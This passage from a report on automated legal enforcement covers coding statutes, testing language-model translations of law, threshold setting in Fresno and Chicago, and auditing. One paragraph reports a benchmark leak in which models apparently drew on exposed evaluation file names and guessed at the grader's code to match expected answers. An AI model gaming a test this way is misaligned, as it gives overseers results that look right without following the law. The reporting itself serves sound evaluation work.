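The 87% may not be due to the method alone, because the researchers monitored those students while they worked, and the unmonitored students were coding different provisions. Two groups trained and supervised by the same people can also agree on the same mistake. With only three coders in one experiment and two groups in the other, the exact percentages don't mean much. The results do support having coders agree on terms and conventions before they start and then compare their rules as well as their vocabulary.

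Witt and colleagues recommend that a team have expertise in at least the subject matter of the law, statutory interpretation and programming. They suggest splitting provisions finely at first, because merging conditions later is easier than recovering a missing one. They also had coders put an asterisk on terms that need human interpretation. An enforcement agency could use the asterisks to send cases to a person, just as Traficom sends a case to a person when the car's owner replies to its letter.

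Their most useful warning is that a programmer who restructures a rule to suit the programming language or the team's conventions can change its legal meaning without noticing. The lawyer therefore has to check the rule again afterwards.

### Testing against answers the author did not write

A lawyer can check code by reading it next to the statute, and some programming languages make this easier. Catala, which French researchers designed for translating legislation, lets the author place each piece of code beside the passage it implements. *Catala* (2021), the paper that introduced the language, includes a small study in which French lawyers took a two-hour course and then examined code for a section of the US tax code. The researchers had planted a bug. Seven lawyers said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, and two of those seven spotted the bug.

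The researchers found this very encouraging, given how little training the lawyers had. For an agency, it matters more that the other five were willing to certify code with an error in it. An agency's own lawyers would probably do better, because those in the study were working with foreign law and an unfamiliar language. But a lawyer's signature is not enough, and the agency also has to run the code.

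The Catala team checked its version of France's family benefits against the official simulator, and the results matched. The work also exposed a rule missing from OpenFisca, an open-source program for calculating taxes and benefits, according to Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*. A match with a simulator covers only the cases tested, and both programs could contain the same misreading of the law. A related French project rebuilt the income tax software, and the new version passed all 476 usable test cases for 2018 from the tax administration's private collection. This is a stronger test because lawyers wrote the cases and worked out the expected answers from the law.

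When a provision has more than one plausible reading, an agency can code them all and see how much the results differ. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) did this for Italy's electoral law, using the complete data from the 2022 general election. Different readings produced different lists of elected deputies, and one of them matched the official result. An agency could likewise run competing readings on last year's cases. If two readings give the same answer in every case, the lawyers can choose one quickly. If the answers differ in thousands of cases, a senior official should make the choice and record it, or the legislature should clarify the law.

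The largest of these tests concerns whether Korean companies count as small or medium-sized enterprises, a status that brings tax, finance and procurement benefits. Bae coded the legal definition by hand and compared the results with the status that listed companies stated in their annual reports. The coded rule matched the reported status in 89.1% of 10,901 company-years, which covered 1,677 companies over the financial years 2015 to 2023.

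Most of the disagreements in the other 10.9% seem to come from missing facts, which better code could not fix without better data. Bae examined a sample of 60 disagreements and judged that about a third involved a requirement on company ownership that the code left out. Another quarter or so involved a grace period that a company had already used before the data began. Some of the companies were probably wrong about their own status too.

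The comparison also helped with a disputed provision. In 2015 Korea changed its definition of a small or medium-sized company, but companies that qualified under the old rules kept their status until the end of March 2018. After that date, a company that was too large under the new rules either lost its status at once or got a further three-year grace period, depending on how one reads a single sentence. Bae had coded the stricter reading. The two readings gave different answers in 189 company-years, and the companies' reports supported the stricter reading in 130 of them.

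Companies cannot settle what a law means, as Bae acknowledges, but a company that gives up a valuable status has some reason to read the provision carefully first. The result also depended on accurate records. The split between the readings was close until Bae corrected errors that software had made in extracting the companies' statements. An agency that tests its code against old files should first check a sample of them by hand, particularly those that bear on a disputed point.

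An enforcement agency usually has a large stock of decided cases, so it could run a similar test. But officials made most of those decisions and may have made them badly. Code that perfectly matched the old decisions of the Dutch grants office would have reproduced its informal rule against women students. A better approach is to check whether each mismatch arose because the code is wrong, the old decision was wrong, or the system lacks a fact that the official had. Cases decided by a court deserve the most weight, though there will be fewer of them. This testing happens before launch and doesn't replace sampling live decisions afterwards.

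### Choosing the version that governs the case

Laws change, and an agency often decides a case months after the event. Bae shows that neither the text in force on the day of the event nor the text in force on the day of the decision is reliably the right one for the program to apply.

In Korea, the provision that let companies keep their old status was in the addenda to an amending decree, not in the main text of the definition. Without it in the code, agreement with the companies' reports for 2015 to 2017 was between 83% and 86%. Adding it, along with a smaller rule that a company can use the grace period only once, raised agreement to between 89% and 90%. By contrast, Bae found that applying the 2025 revenue ceilings to the earlier years hardly changed overall agreement. In this case, including the transitional provisions mattered more than updating every number.

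In US income tax, by contrast, the amounts change every year, and the tax authority publishes them in the autumn before the year they apply to. A program that uses the latest document can therefore apply next year's figures to the current year. In Bae's comparison, using the previous year's law changed the tax by 1% or more on half of 2,000 synthetic returns.

The author therefore needs to record when each version of a provision came into force, which events it covers, when any transitional rule ends and which earlier cases still fall under the old law. If a speed limit fell from 50 to 30 on 1 June, a program checking on 10 June whether someone driving at 45 on 28 May was speeding would have to use the old limit. This case needs a test, because a program that looks up the current limit would issue a fine.

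Some changes to a law can't be written as code. German hospitals must perform a minimum number of certain operations to remain entitled to offer them, and health insurers can challenge a hospital's forecast if they have "justified substantial doubts". Among hospitals below the threshold, the share that remained entitled rose from 34% to 64% over the period Bae examined. A threshold rule could not have reproduced those decisions, because they depended on an evaluation whose standard changed. When an amendment adds a phrase like "justified substantial doubts", the code's author should take the affected cases out of the automatic procedure.

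### Language models as translators of statutes

Language models can now turn a statute into a working program in minutes. An agency that uses them has to distinguish errors that stop the program from silent errors, where the program runs but gives a plausible wrong answer. If the program crashes, runs out of time or returns nothing, staff know that they need to fix it. Silent errors are much worse in enforcement because they lead to fines.

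In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026) gave models from 2025 nine edited sections of the US tax code and asked how much tax each of 100 invented households owed. In one version of the test, the model calculated the tax itself. In another, it wrote the relevant rules and facts as a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules, and a separate engine ran the program. The researchers also tested asking for two programs and accepting an answer only if both produced it.

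| Model and method | Right | Silently wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, calculating directly | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5, writing a program | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5, two programs that must agree | 31 | 5 | 64 |
| o3, writing a program | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| o3, two programs that must agree | 65 | 9 | 26 |

GPT-5 was right less often when it wrote a program, but its silent errors fell from 24 to 13. Requiring two programs to agree cut them to 5 but left 64 households without an answer. About one in seven of the 36 answers given was still wrong, since a model that misreads a provision once may misread it the same way again. Newer models would presumably do better, but the task was easier than real legislation in one respect, because the people who built the test had edited the statutes to remove ambiguities.

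Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked GPT-4 to translate four legal statements into code. Three of the translations had silent errors, meaning the code ran and looked right but contained the wrong rule. Two of those put an obligation on the wrong people, and in one of the two the model had written the correct expectation in the comments beside the faulty code. Four statements are too few to estimate an error rate, and GPT-4 is long out of date, but a reviewer should still not treat correct comments as evidence that the code is correct, whether a model or a person wrote both.

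In the more recent Korean study, from November 2026, Bae had four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, write the rule for company status from different selections of the law. When Bae gave Gemini exactly the right provisions, its programs agreed with Bae's hand-written rule 98.9% of the time and with the companies' reports 89.0% of the time. Bae's rule agreed with those reports 89.1% of the time, so on this task Gemini translated the law into code about as well as Bae did.

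The gap between 98.9% and 89.0% shows a risk in how agencies test such programs. If the person who wrote the model answer also marks the test, a program gets credit for repeating that person's mistakes and leaving out the same facts. Gemini's programs scored 93.9% against Bae's rule even when the model was given no legal text and had only its training to rely on. An agency that looked only at that score might conclude that its translation was nearly finished.

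A program's results can depend heavily on which provisions the model receives. For companies covered by the transitional provision, Opus's programs matched 93.5% of the reports for 2015 when the material included that provision, and 34.8% when the model received a fixed list of the main articles. Both sets of programs ran. But in a planned comparison, Bae found no way of selecting the law that was better across all four models, partly because some models had already learned the missing provisions or reached the same result another way.

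That other route produced an especially awkward silent error. A program written without the transitional provision used the ordinary three-year grace period to give companies the status they would have had anyway. Its answers were right through the 2017 financial year, though for the wrong legal reason, and became wrong from 2018 on the reading that Bae adopted. The program would have passed a test on the first three years. Step 1 of the procedure might have caught the error, because a lawyer following the link from the code to the grace period could have asked why that period applied to these companies.

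The people running such a test also have to keep the answers away from the model, because a program that imitates the expected answers can pass without following the law. Bae withdrew a first round of results because the names of evaluation files had appeared in 33 of 78 logs. In that round, a model given no legal text had produced the correct revenue ceiling every time, compared with 60% of the time after Bae isolated the model. In a related German test, a model's working notes included guesses about what the benchmark author's code looked like.

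An agency could also skip the translation and have a model apply the statute to each case. Simpson, Kozak and Doake argue against this in *Confidently Wrong* (2026). They work for Aethis, which sells a system in which a model writes the rules once and a fixed engine applies them. They tested models on rules with nested exceptions, of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 7 of 68 scenarios about an invented spacecraft law wrong, and it got all 7 wrong again in each of ten repeats. By April, a model with the same name got most of those 7 right. GPT-5.4's accuracy on insurance rules similarly rose from 96.6% to 100%.

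Newer models have replaced both, and the company has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Its engine matched the expected answers in all 225 scenarios of the main benchmark, but this mostly shows that the engine applies its rules consistently. Getting the rules right is harder. The finding about drift is more convincing. An agency has to be able to show which rule it applied to a driver in March, which is hard if the supplier changes the model in April without notice. A fixed program doesn't have this problem, even if a model helped to write it.

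So it makes sense to use a model to draft the code quickly, but the lawyer still has to approve each interpretive choice, including those the model made without flagging them. Models can help find those choices. Bae cites Vernie and Grabmair (2026), whose software searches for situations where model-written versions of the same EU provision give different answers. Each such situation reveals either a mistake in one version or a real ambiguity.

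Finland requires a person to write the rules, but it may be unclear whether a person wrote a rule that a model drafted. An official who rewrites the draft line by line has a good claim to have written it, and a stronger claim than one who only approves it.

### When the code is wrong from the start

In September 2004 Colorado began using a new computer system to decide who qualified for Medicaid (public health cover for people on low incomes), food stamps and other benefits. *Technological Due Process* (2008), by the law professor Danielle Citron, reports that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system by April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. Another stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, in violation of Colorado law.

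In these cases the programmers had in effect made new law, probably without meaning to, and nobody with the authority to do so had approved it. The disputed Korean sentence, by contrast, was a close question of interpretation. Linking code to provisions would have been a good defence against the Medicaid error in particular, because whoever coded the income limit would have found no provision to link it to. Citron recommended that agencies test their systems on expected and unexpected scenarios designed by independent policy experts. One test case with a cancer patient whose income was above the invented limit would have exposed the rule before it affected anyone. Citron also recommended that vendors release their source code.

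### When the law changes and the code does not

The Australian failure began with code that people had written for an earlier version of the law. The Targeted Compliance Framework suspends, reduces or cancels the benefit payments of jobseekers who miss appointments or other obligations. From April 2022, an amendment gave the decision-maker discretion over certain cancellations, so a person had to consider the jobseeker's circumstances first. The system kept cancelling payments automatically, and was still doing so when the royal commission on Robodebt reported. The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2025), in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, found that 964 people had lost their payments in this way by July 2024.

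That is about 36 people a month, few enough to go unnoticed in the statistics of a national benefits system. The software also showed no sign of trouble, because it was doing what its developers designed it to do. Tests from before April 2022 would still have passed. The only way to find the fault was to compare the code with the new text of the law.

The amendment had turned a rule with a fixed outcome into one that needed judgement, so updating the code would not have been enough. An amendment can do this by replacing "must" with "may", which a programmer scanning for new amounts or dates could easily miss. The right response was to stop the automatic cancellations and give the cases to officials. In Finland, such a change would also have required a new deployment decision.

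An agency can guard against this if it has kept a record of which legal provision each line of its code depends on. When a legislature passes an amendment, the person responsible for tracking changes to the law looks up every line that depends on the amended provision, and a lawyer decides whether each line is still correct and whether a machine may still apply it. They have to finish this before the amendment takes effect. If they don't, the agency should switch off the automatic procedure for the affected cases on that date and have people decide them until the code is ready.

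## Setting thresholds, tolerances and penalties

Code that follows a statute exactly can still contain numbers that the statute doesn't supply. Somebody has to choose how far above the speed limit a camera triggers, how long after a light turns red a driver can still cross without a ticket, and how much a second offence costs. These values look technical, and agencies often leave them to technical staff, but changing one can multiply the number of fines without anybody amending the law.

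A tolerance on a speed camera can allow for measurement error or spare drivers who were speeding slightly. Suppose the limit is 50 kilometres an hour and the radar can be wrong by up to 3. A driver measured at 52 may have been doing 49, so a margin of 3 keeps the agency from fining people who were not speeding. A margin of 10 also spares drivers who were certainly speeding but whom the agency has decided not to fine. Engineers can work out the first margin by testing the radar, but they have no special authority over the second, which is a decision about how strictly to apply the law.

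Measurement error also raises a policy question, because few systems can completely separate the guilty from the innocent. A stricter setting usually catches more real breaches but also penalises more innocent people. Testing can establish how many of each, but not how many wrongful sanctions are worth accepting to catch one more breach.

### When a breach is probable enough

A formula connects the threshold to that choice. Let p be the probability that a case is a real breach, C1 the loss from a wrongful sanction and C2 the loss from a missed violation. Assume for now that correct outcomes cause no loss.

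If the agency sanctions, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. If it lets the case go, the expected cost is p × C2. Sanctioning is at least as good when

(1 − p) × C1 ≤ p × C2

which rearranges to

p ≥ C1 / (C1 + C2)

If a wrongful sanction and a missed violation are equally bad, the agency should sanction whenever a breach is at least 50% likely. If a wrongful sanction is nine times as bad, the threshold should be 90%. If a missed violation is three times as bad, the threshold should be 25%.

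Setting a threshold requires only a judgement of how bad a wrongful penalty is relative to a missed violation. Every threshold implies such a judgement, even if nobody discussed it. A tax office that automatically penalises every return with a well-calibrated fraud score of 60% or more is treating a wrongful penalty as one and a half times as bad as a missed fraud. Its managers might disagree with that ratio if someone asked them.

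The harm from an error also depends on the size of the penalty and the seriousness of the offence. A wrongful €1,000 penalty does more harm than a wrongful €50 one, so whoever raises the fine should usually require more certainty as well. Missing a driver who is 40 over the limit is worse than missing one who is 4 over.

### Comparing two settings

The person tuning an enforcement system often has to choose between a few settings with known error rates. Suppose a camera system records 1,000,000 passages a year, of which 10,000 are real breaches. Setting A catches 95% of the breaches and wrongly flags 0.5% of innocent passages. Setting B catches 80% and wrongly flags 0.05%.

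| | Setting A | Setting B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct fines | 9,500 | 8,000 |
| Missed violations | 500 | 2,000 |
| Wrongful fines | 4,950 | 495 |
| Share of fines that are correct | 66% | 94% |

The errors under A add up to 4,950 × C1 + 500 × C2, and those under B to 495 × C1 + 2,000 × C2. A is better only if 4,455 × C1 is less than 1,500 × C2, so a wrongful fine has to count for less than about a third as much as a missed violation. That weighting would be hard to defend for a speeding fine, but it might be reasonable if the "sanction" were only a letter asking for an explanation.

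Moving from B to A adds 5,955 fines, of which only 1,500, about 25%, are correct. This matches the formula, which gives a threshold of 25% when a wrongful fine counts a third as much as a missed violation. A manager who saw only that 66% of A's fines were correct would overrate the change. Anyone who proposes a stricter setting should therefore have to report how many of the additional fines would be correct.

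The formula's weakest assumption is that correct outcomes cost nothing. A correct fine still takes money from somebody, uses staff time and may cause a complaint. If K is the cost of a correct sanction, the rule becomes p ≥ C1 / (C1 + C2 − K). When K is at least as large as C2, sanctioning isn't worthwhile even if the breach is certain. This is the argument for forgiving someone who drove 2 kilometres an hour too fast. The cost of correct sanctions also matters a great deal when a machine starts to catch everyone, as Fresno, California, found.

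### The Fresno water-meter experiment

Fresno has restricted summer lawn watering to three nights a week since the mid-1990s. Five part-time inspectors enforced the rule by looking for wet lawns, and they issued 3,113 fines in 2016. By then the city had installed smart meters, which report water use every fifteen minutes, at all 114,508 single-family homes. Browne, Gazze and colleagues (2023) used the meter readings in *Man vs. Machine* to work out what the inspectors were missing. About 68% of households had used a suspicious amount of water during banned hours at least once in the summer of 2016. The city had issued a warning or fine for only 0.4% of the hours in violation.

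In 2018 the researchers and the city tested the effects of using the meters for enforcement. Meter readings don't show whether water went to a sprinkler or a shower, so the city had to choose an hourly amount above which it would presume that a household was watering outdoors. It chose 300 gallons, or about 1,100 litres.

The experiment ran from July to September and covered 88,904 households, which the researchers assigned at random to twelve groups. Some households stayed under in-person inspection, and the others faced automated enforcement with a threshold of 300, 500 or 700 gallons an hour. Within each of the four arrangements, households faced fines at 100%, 50% or 25% of the normal amount. The control group, with inspectors and normal fines, included 45% of the households, and each of the other eleven groups included about 5%.

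The normal schedule was fairly gentle. The first violation brought a warning, the second a $50 fine and the third a $100 fine. The city sanctioned a household at most once a month. The average monthly water bill was about $79.

Across all the automated groups, the share of households fined rose from 0.1% to about 14%. Violations fell by 17%, from 3.7 to 3.1 hours a month per household, and water use fell by 2.9%. The reduction in water use grew from 1.5% in July to about 4% in September, and some of it lasted into the autumn, after the summer restrictions had ended.

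Complaints increased much more than compliance did. Each month 0.12% of households in the control group called the city to complain about or dispute enforcement, compared with about 0.9% under automation. The paper's headline figure is an increase of 1,102%, but its main results table implies about 640%. The city couldn't keep up with the calls, and it stopped issuing sanctions for violations from 1 to 12 August to clear the backlog.

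The three thresholds produced quite different results. The figures below average the paper's estimates across the three fine levels and count every hour above 300 gallons as a violation, whichever threshold the household faced.

| Enforcement | Households fined | Violations per month | Change in water use | Households complaining each month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectors, normal fines | 0.1% | 3.7 | – | 0.1% |
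| Meter, 700 gallons | 4% | 3.4 | −1% | 0.3% |
| Meter, 500 gallons | 11% | 3.1 | −2% | 0.8% |
| Meter, 300 gallons | 27% | 2.8 | −5% | 1.6% |

Raising the threshold from 300 to 500 gallons kept about two-thirds of the reduction in violations, with about two-fifths as many fined households and complaints. But it saved less than half as much water, and saving water was the purpose of the rule. So the city largely had to choose between saving more water and reducing political conflict. At 700 gallons, the effect on water use was too small to distinguish from chance.

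Cutting the fines made little difference to violations, water use or complaints. At the 300-gallon threshold, violations fell by about 0.94 a month with the normal fines and 0.96 with fines a quarter of that size. This doesn't show that the size of a fine never matters, since the city issued fines in only two of the three months and put them on the following month's bill. But it suggests that certainty of detection, and perhaps the letter itself, accounted for most of the drop in violations. Fresno could probably have set much lower fines and saved about as much water.

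*A Three-Month Randomized Controlled Trial of Automated Enforcement*, a review by Arnold Ventures, which funded the experiment, judged the trial well conducted and named its short length as the main limitation. A permanent programme might have saved more water, because people would have had time to buy sprinkler timers or replace their lawns.

### Why Fresno gave up

The city suspended fines the day after the pilot ended. In April 2019 its council voted unanimously to allow more hours of watering, raise the threshold to 400 gallons and halve the maximum fine to $100. The council also barred the city from basing fines on meter readings, which in effect ended automated enforcement.

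Some people were angry about possible errors. Of 1,370 complaints and disputes, 176 concerned filling, draining or using a pool, pond or spa, which uses a lot of water without anyone watering a lawn. Some callers objected to the experiment because a lottery had given their neighbours a more generous threshold. Fresno residents had also opposed meters before. A taxpayers' group sued to block them in 2006, and the city charter for a time prohibited using them for billing.

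Still, according to Browne and colleagues, most complaints came from people who did not understand why the policy existed. More accurate meters would not have prevented these calls, in which people typically asked why they had received a notice, defended their water use and finally asked for help with their sprinkler timers.

The average household under in-person inspection paid about 3 cents a month in fines. With meters, at the city's chosen settings of 300 gallons and normal fines, it paid nearly $8. To bring the average back to 3 cents with the same violations, the city would have had to cut the $50 fine to about 20 cents. Introducing the meters without changing the fines made the watering rule some 260 times as expensive to break, which nobody had proposed.

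Hartzog and colleagues had warned of this problem, arguing that legislatures write many laws expecting officers to miss most breaches. Fresno's experience supports their warning, although it doesn't show that the old arrangement was right. The rule had been failing, and a city in a drought had good reason to enforce it better. The council's mistake was to keep a rule and a schedule of fines that had been tolerable only because almost nobody got caught. Before automating enforcement, it could have decided how much it wanted an ordinary household to pay over a summer, then set the fine and the threshold to match.

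The city's wealthier households and heavy water users made a disproportionate share of the complaint calls, although automation reduced water use by similar percentages across income groups. An agency that adjusts its settings in response to complaints will tend to suit the people who complain most.

### Chicago lowers its speed-camera threshold

Speed cameras near Chicago's schools and parks had been issuing $35 tickets for driving 10 miles an hour over the limit and $100 tickets for going faster. In October 2020 Mayor Lori Lightfoot proposed lowering the threshold for a $35 ticket to 6 miles an hour over, and the city council approved the change in the 2021 budget. According to ProPublica's *Chicago’s “Race-Neutral” Traffic Cameras Ticket Black and Latino Drivers the Most*, she presented it as a safety measure after a rise in traffic deaths, while many observers saw it as a way to raise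 money.

Tickets under the new threshold began on 1 March 2021. The cameras recorded about 27,000 violations in February and more than 326,000 in March, according to WBEZ's *Would lowering the citywide speed limit actually slow down Chicago drivers?* (2024). A few more cameras were operating in March, but they can't explain a twelvefold rise. Drivers adjusted slowly over the following years. In the year to February 2024, the cameras still recorded about three times as many violations as in the last year under the old threshold.

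About 85% of Chicago's speed-camera tickets that carried a fine were for driving 6 to 10 miles an hour over the limit. The City of Chicago's *Automated Enforcement Program 2023 Annual Report* lists about 1.3 million of these tickets and 224,000 for driving faster.

Much less is known about how the lower threshold affected safety. When the council was debating a repeal in July 2022, ProPublica found that nobody had analysed this in any depth. City officials defended the threshold with *Red-Light and Speed Cameras*, a study they had commissioned from Sutton and Tilahun, two researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago. It found that the cameras had reduced expected fatal and severe-injury crashes by 15%, but its data came from before the change. It also found little relationship between the number of tickets a camera issued and its effect on safety, according to Tucker's *UIC Study Shows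 Little Relationship Between Chicago Speed Cameras' Safety Impact*.

The city reported that average speeds past the cameras dropped by about 1 mile an hour after the change and that tickets for going 11 or more miles an hour over the limit fell. This is mildly encouraging, but speeds may have been falling for other reasons. A later document, the City of Chicago's *Chicago Automated Speed Enforcement Camera Before and After Safety Impact Analysis*, compares crashes in 2022–23 with those in 2012–13, when the city had barely begun to install cameras, so it can't separate the effect of the threshold from that of the cameras. It also reports a 46% drop in pedestrian and bicycle crashes near cameras, but its counts fell from 496 to 340, a drop of 31%.

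The city could have learned more by first lowering the threshold at a random half of its cameras and comparing them with the rest, much as Fresno compared its groups. Severe crashes might have been too rare to show a difference within a few months, but the city could probably have got a first answer from vehicle speeds.

The evidence on who paid the fines is better. Between 2015 and 2019, households in majority-Black postal areas received more than twice as many camera tickets as those in majority-white areas, according to ProPublica. The city had spread its cameras fairly evenly, but wide, empty roads encourage speeding more than narrow streets full of crossings do. In 2020, one camera on a four-lane road in a majority-Black neighbourhood issued 22,389 tickets for driving at least 11 mph over the limit, while another beside a park in a whiter, richer area issued five. Officials had known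 about the disparity for six months when the mayor proposed the lower threshold. It persisted in the first two months of ticketing at that threshold.

Late penalties, which raise a $35 ticket to $85, made the burden more unequal. Almost half of low-income residents' tickets incur extra charges, compared with 17% of upper-income residents' tickets. If those rates hold for the $35 tickets, the same offence costs a low-income driver about $60 on average and a richer one about $44. Anyone who sets a threshold by considering only the $35 will underestimate what a ticket costs drivers, whether it is wrongful or correct. The city has since introduced a relief scheme for low-income drivers.

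The lower threshold was still in force in 2025, when the city added 50 cameras and speed-camera revenue reached $64.2 million, according to Rossi (2026) in *Chicago speed cameras ticket drivers every 48 seconds*, an article for the advocacy group Illinois Policy. In Fresno, where wealthier households made many of the complaints, automated enforcement lasted three months. Two cities can't establish a pattern, but the contrast is a reason to check who pays the fines under a given setting, even if they haven't complained.

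### Controlling changes to a setting

Chicago made a badly controlled change to its red-light camera enforcement in 2014. While the city was switching contractors, its transport department let the new contractor issue tickets at lights where the yellow phase had lasted slightly less than three seconds, the previous minimum. This produced 77,000 additional tickets at $100 each, according to the ABA Journal's *Chicago generated 77,000 additional red-light tickets by shortening yellow-light times, report says*. The headline is misleading, because the city had changed only the standard for whom to cite, not the lights. The city's inspector general, Joseph Ferguson, pointed this out and added that nearly all of these drivers were still breaking the law, as quoted in Streetsblog Chicago's *Inspector General Issues a Reality Check on Trib’s Red Light Cam Spin* (2014).

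Ferguson had a point about the drivers, but the city should have made a proper decision before changing whom it penalised, a change worth $7.7 million. The city later restored the three-second minimum. The inspector general's staff had also investigated sudden spikes in tickets at twelve intersections. They traced one to a change in system settings, but couldn't find the cause at nine others. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Review of Red Light Camera Program Management* (2014) cites newspaper reporting that transport officials hadn't noticed the spikes until journalists told them.

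In 2017 the city lengthened the grace period after a light turns red from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. This time it acted on a Northwestern University study, which had concluded that the change would be fairer and preserve the safety benefits. Officials also knew roughly how much money the city stood to lose, which was more than $17 million in 2017 alone, because about 29% of the 586,415 red-light tickets in 2016 fell within the added two-tenths of a second (The Washington Times, 2017).

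An agency can build the better practice into a procedure with six steps.

1. Settle who may approve the change. The size of the adjustment is a poor guide, since a fraction of a second can matter to tens of thousands of drivers. It is better to go by how many of last year's decisions would have come out differently. If the number is more than trivial, the responsible official should approve the change by name, and a contractor should never be able to make it alone. When a council has to vote, it should do so separately from the budget, so that members can reject the setting without leaving a hole in the city's finances.

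2. Record the old and new values, the exact time of the switch, the reason, the approver and the expected effect on fines and errors. The record should also state how bad a wrongful sanction is assumed to be compared with a missed violation. Investigators who find a spike in tickets can then check whether a change in settings caused it.

3. Try the new value on past data and break the results down by neighbourhood and, where possible, by income. This is easy when relaxing a threshold, because the agency already has the cases it would drop. When tightening one, it may have no record of the people it used to ignore, and the system may have to run for a few weeks without issuing sanctions. Fresno had the data. Its readings from 2017 implied about 12,000 violations a day at the 300-gallon threshold, so the city could have foreseen the flood of notices. Past data will overstate the eventual number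 of fines because people adapt, but in Fresno violations fell by only 17%.

4. Give people a warning period. Chicago sent warning notices from January 2021 and began fining in March, according to Streetsblog Chicago's *New data shows Chicago’s speed cameras are effective in preventing traffic deaths* (2021). For a new camera, the City of Chicago describes 30 days of warnings followed by two weeks without enforcement, so that the letters have time to arrive. A driver's first ticket after that carries no fine. Warnings may do some of the work of fines, since Fresno households reduced their water use soon after receiving a notice, though some would probably have done so anyway after an unusually heavy week.

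5. Check that staff can handle the objections. Browne and colleagues estimated that automation across the whole city would bring about 4,090 extra calls in a summer, but that figure averages over the milder thresholds and fines. At 300 gallons and normal fines, their results imply closer to 9,000. The agency should estimate the load for the setting it actually intends to use, and decide in advance how large a backlog will make it stop issuing new sanctions.

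6. Set a review date, and say beforehand what result would justify keeping the change. For a lower speed threshold, this could be a fall in speeds relative to cameras still on the old setting, without a growing gap in fines between neighbourhoods. The old value should return automatically on that date unless the responsible official signs a renewal and publishes the evidence for it.

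## Auditing the decisions the machine makes

A review date is only useful if somebody can find out by then whether the system's decisions were right. The agency will know how many fines it issued and how many people objected, but objections reveal only some of the errors. An audit can find others by taking decisions the machine has already made and working out what the law required in each. Tests before release can't replace an audit, because they cover only the situations that somebody thought of.

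An auditor first settles the legal standard, then secures the logs, draws a sample, decides each sampled case again from independent evidence, estimates the error rate, traces the causes and reports. The standard has to come first because an auditor who chooses it after seeing the results can make the error rate look high or low.

### The standard and the logs

The auditor has to check the machine's decisions against the law itself. If the auditor checks them against the agency's code or manual, a program that consistently applies a misread statute will appear to make no errors. The auditor also needs to decide how to treat lesser faults. If a driver was speeding but the notice arrived after the legal deadline, the auditor could count this as a wrongful fine or report it separately as a procedural fault, and the audit report needs to state which.

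The auditor next needs a log of every case, including those in which the machine took no action. It should record the inputs at the time, the version of the rule or model, the thresholds and other settings in force, the result, and any change a person made. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, proposes a similar list and warns that a log can be sufficient to replay a decision but not to judge it. Replaying a decision means giving the same inputs to the same version and getting the same answer. This confirms that the machine worked as designed, but the inputs may have been false or the threshold badly chosen.

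In one of Solozobov's examples, a fraud system scores a payment at 0.72 and lets it through because the threshold for review is 0.75. If the payment turns out to be fraud, an investigator who has only the result can't tell whether the model scored it badly or somebody set the threshold too high. Systems that apply written rules produce most of the evidence an investigator needs as they run. Solozobov rates learned models lower, and systems in which several AI agents share a decision lowest. He bases these ratings on analysis rather than tests on working systems, but they fit the trouble agencies have in explaining learned models.

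The logs also have to be complete. Numbering the records in order shows whether any are missing. A hash, a short code calculated from a record and the one before it, shows whether anyone has altered a record.

Privacy rules may conflict with auditing. An agency has good reason to delete photographs of drivers who did nothing wrong, but if it deletes them all immediately, nobody can check whether the machine was right to clear those drivers. Keeping a small random sample for a few months, under strict access rules, seems a reasonable compromise.

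### How much a sample can show

If each decision has a probability p of being wrong, the chance that n randomly drawn decisions contain no errors is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with an error-free sample. That rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Decisions checked, with no errors found | Upper 95% limit on the error rate | Errors this allows in a million decisions |
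| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 5% | 50,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

An agency that has checked 300 fines and found nothing wrong may therefore still be issuing 10,000 wrongful fines in every million.

If the sample contains errors, the auditor can estimate a 95% range for the true error rate, which is roughly e ± 1.96 × √(e(1 − e)/n), where e is the share of wrong decisions in the sample and n is the number of cases sampled. Twelve errors in 400 cases give a rate of 3% and a range from 1.3% to 4.7%, or between 13,000 and 47,000 errors in a million decisions. To halve the width of that range, the auditor needs to sample four times as many cases.

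Random samples are poor at finding errors concentrated in a small group. Suppose a group making up 2% of cases has a 20% error rate, perhaps because the software misreads one kind of number plate, and there are no errors in the other cases. The overall error rate is 0.4%. A random sample of 300 cases has about a 30% chance of containing no errors (0.996^300). If the auditor instead draws 60 cases from that group alone, the chance of finding no errors is 0.8^60, or less than one in 600,000.

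The auditor then has to weight the results by each group's share of all cases. Suppose the sample has 60 cases from the group and 240 from everybody else, and all 12 errors are in the group. The raw error rate is 12 out of 300, or 4%. But the group has an error rate of 20% and makes up only 2% of all cases, so the estimate for the whole system is 2% × 20%, or 0.4%, a tenth of the raw figure.

England's variable speed cameras show how much the choice of cases to audit can matter. About 2,650 of some 6 million activations were false, so a random sample of 300 would have had about an 88% chance of missing the problem. An auditor would have needed to check around 6,800 activations for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. All the errors came from a timing fault, so checking activations in the seconds after a sign changed, against a separate record of what the sign displayed, would have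 been far quicker.

That requires the auditor to guess where errors are likely. Good candidates are cases close to a threshold, cases decided soon after a change in the rule or its settings, and groups whose data come from an unusual source. The auditor should still draw part of the sample at random, because some faults will be where nobody suspects them.

### The cases the machine let go

Auditors who sample only fines can find wrongful ones but not missed violations. They also can't tell whether the machine unfairly misses some groups' violations more often than others'. If a camera rarely spotted phones in the high cabs of lorries, for example, car drivers would get almost all the fines, even though every fine might be correct.

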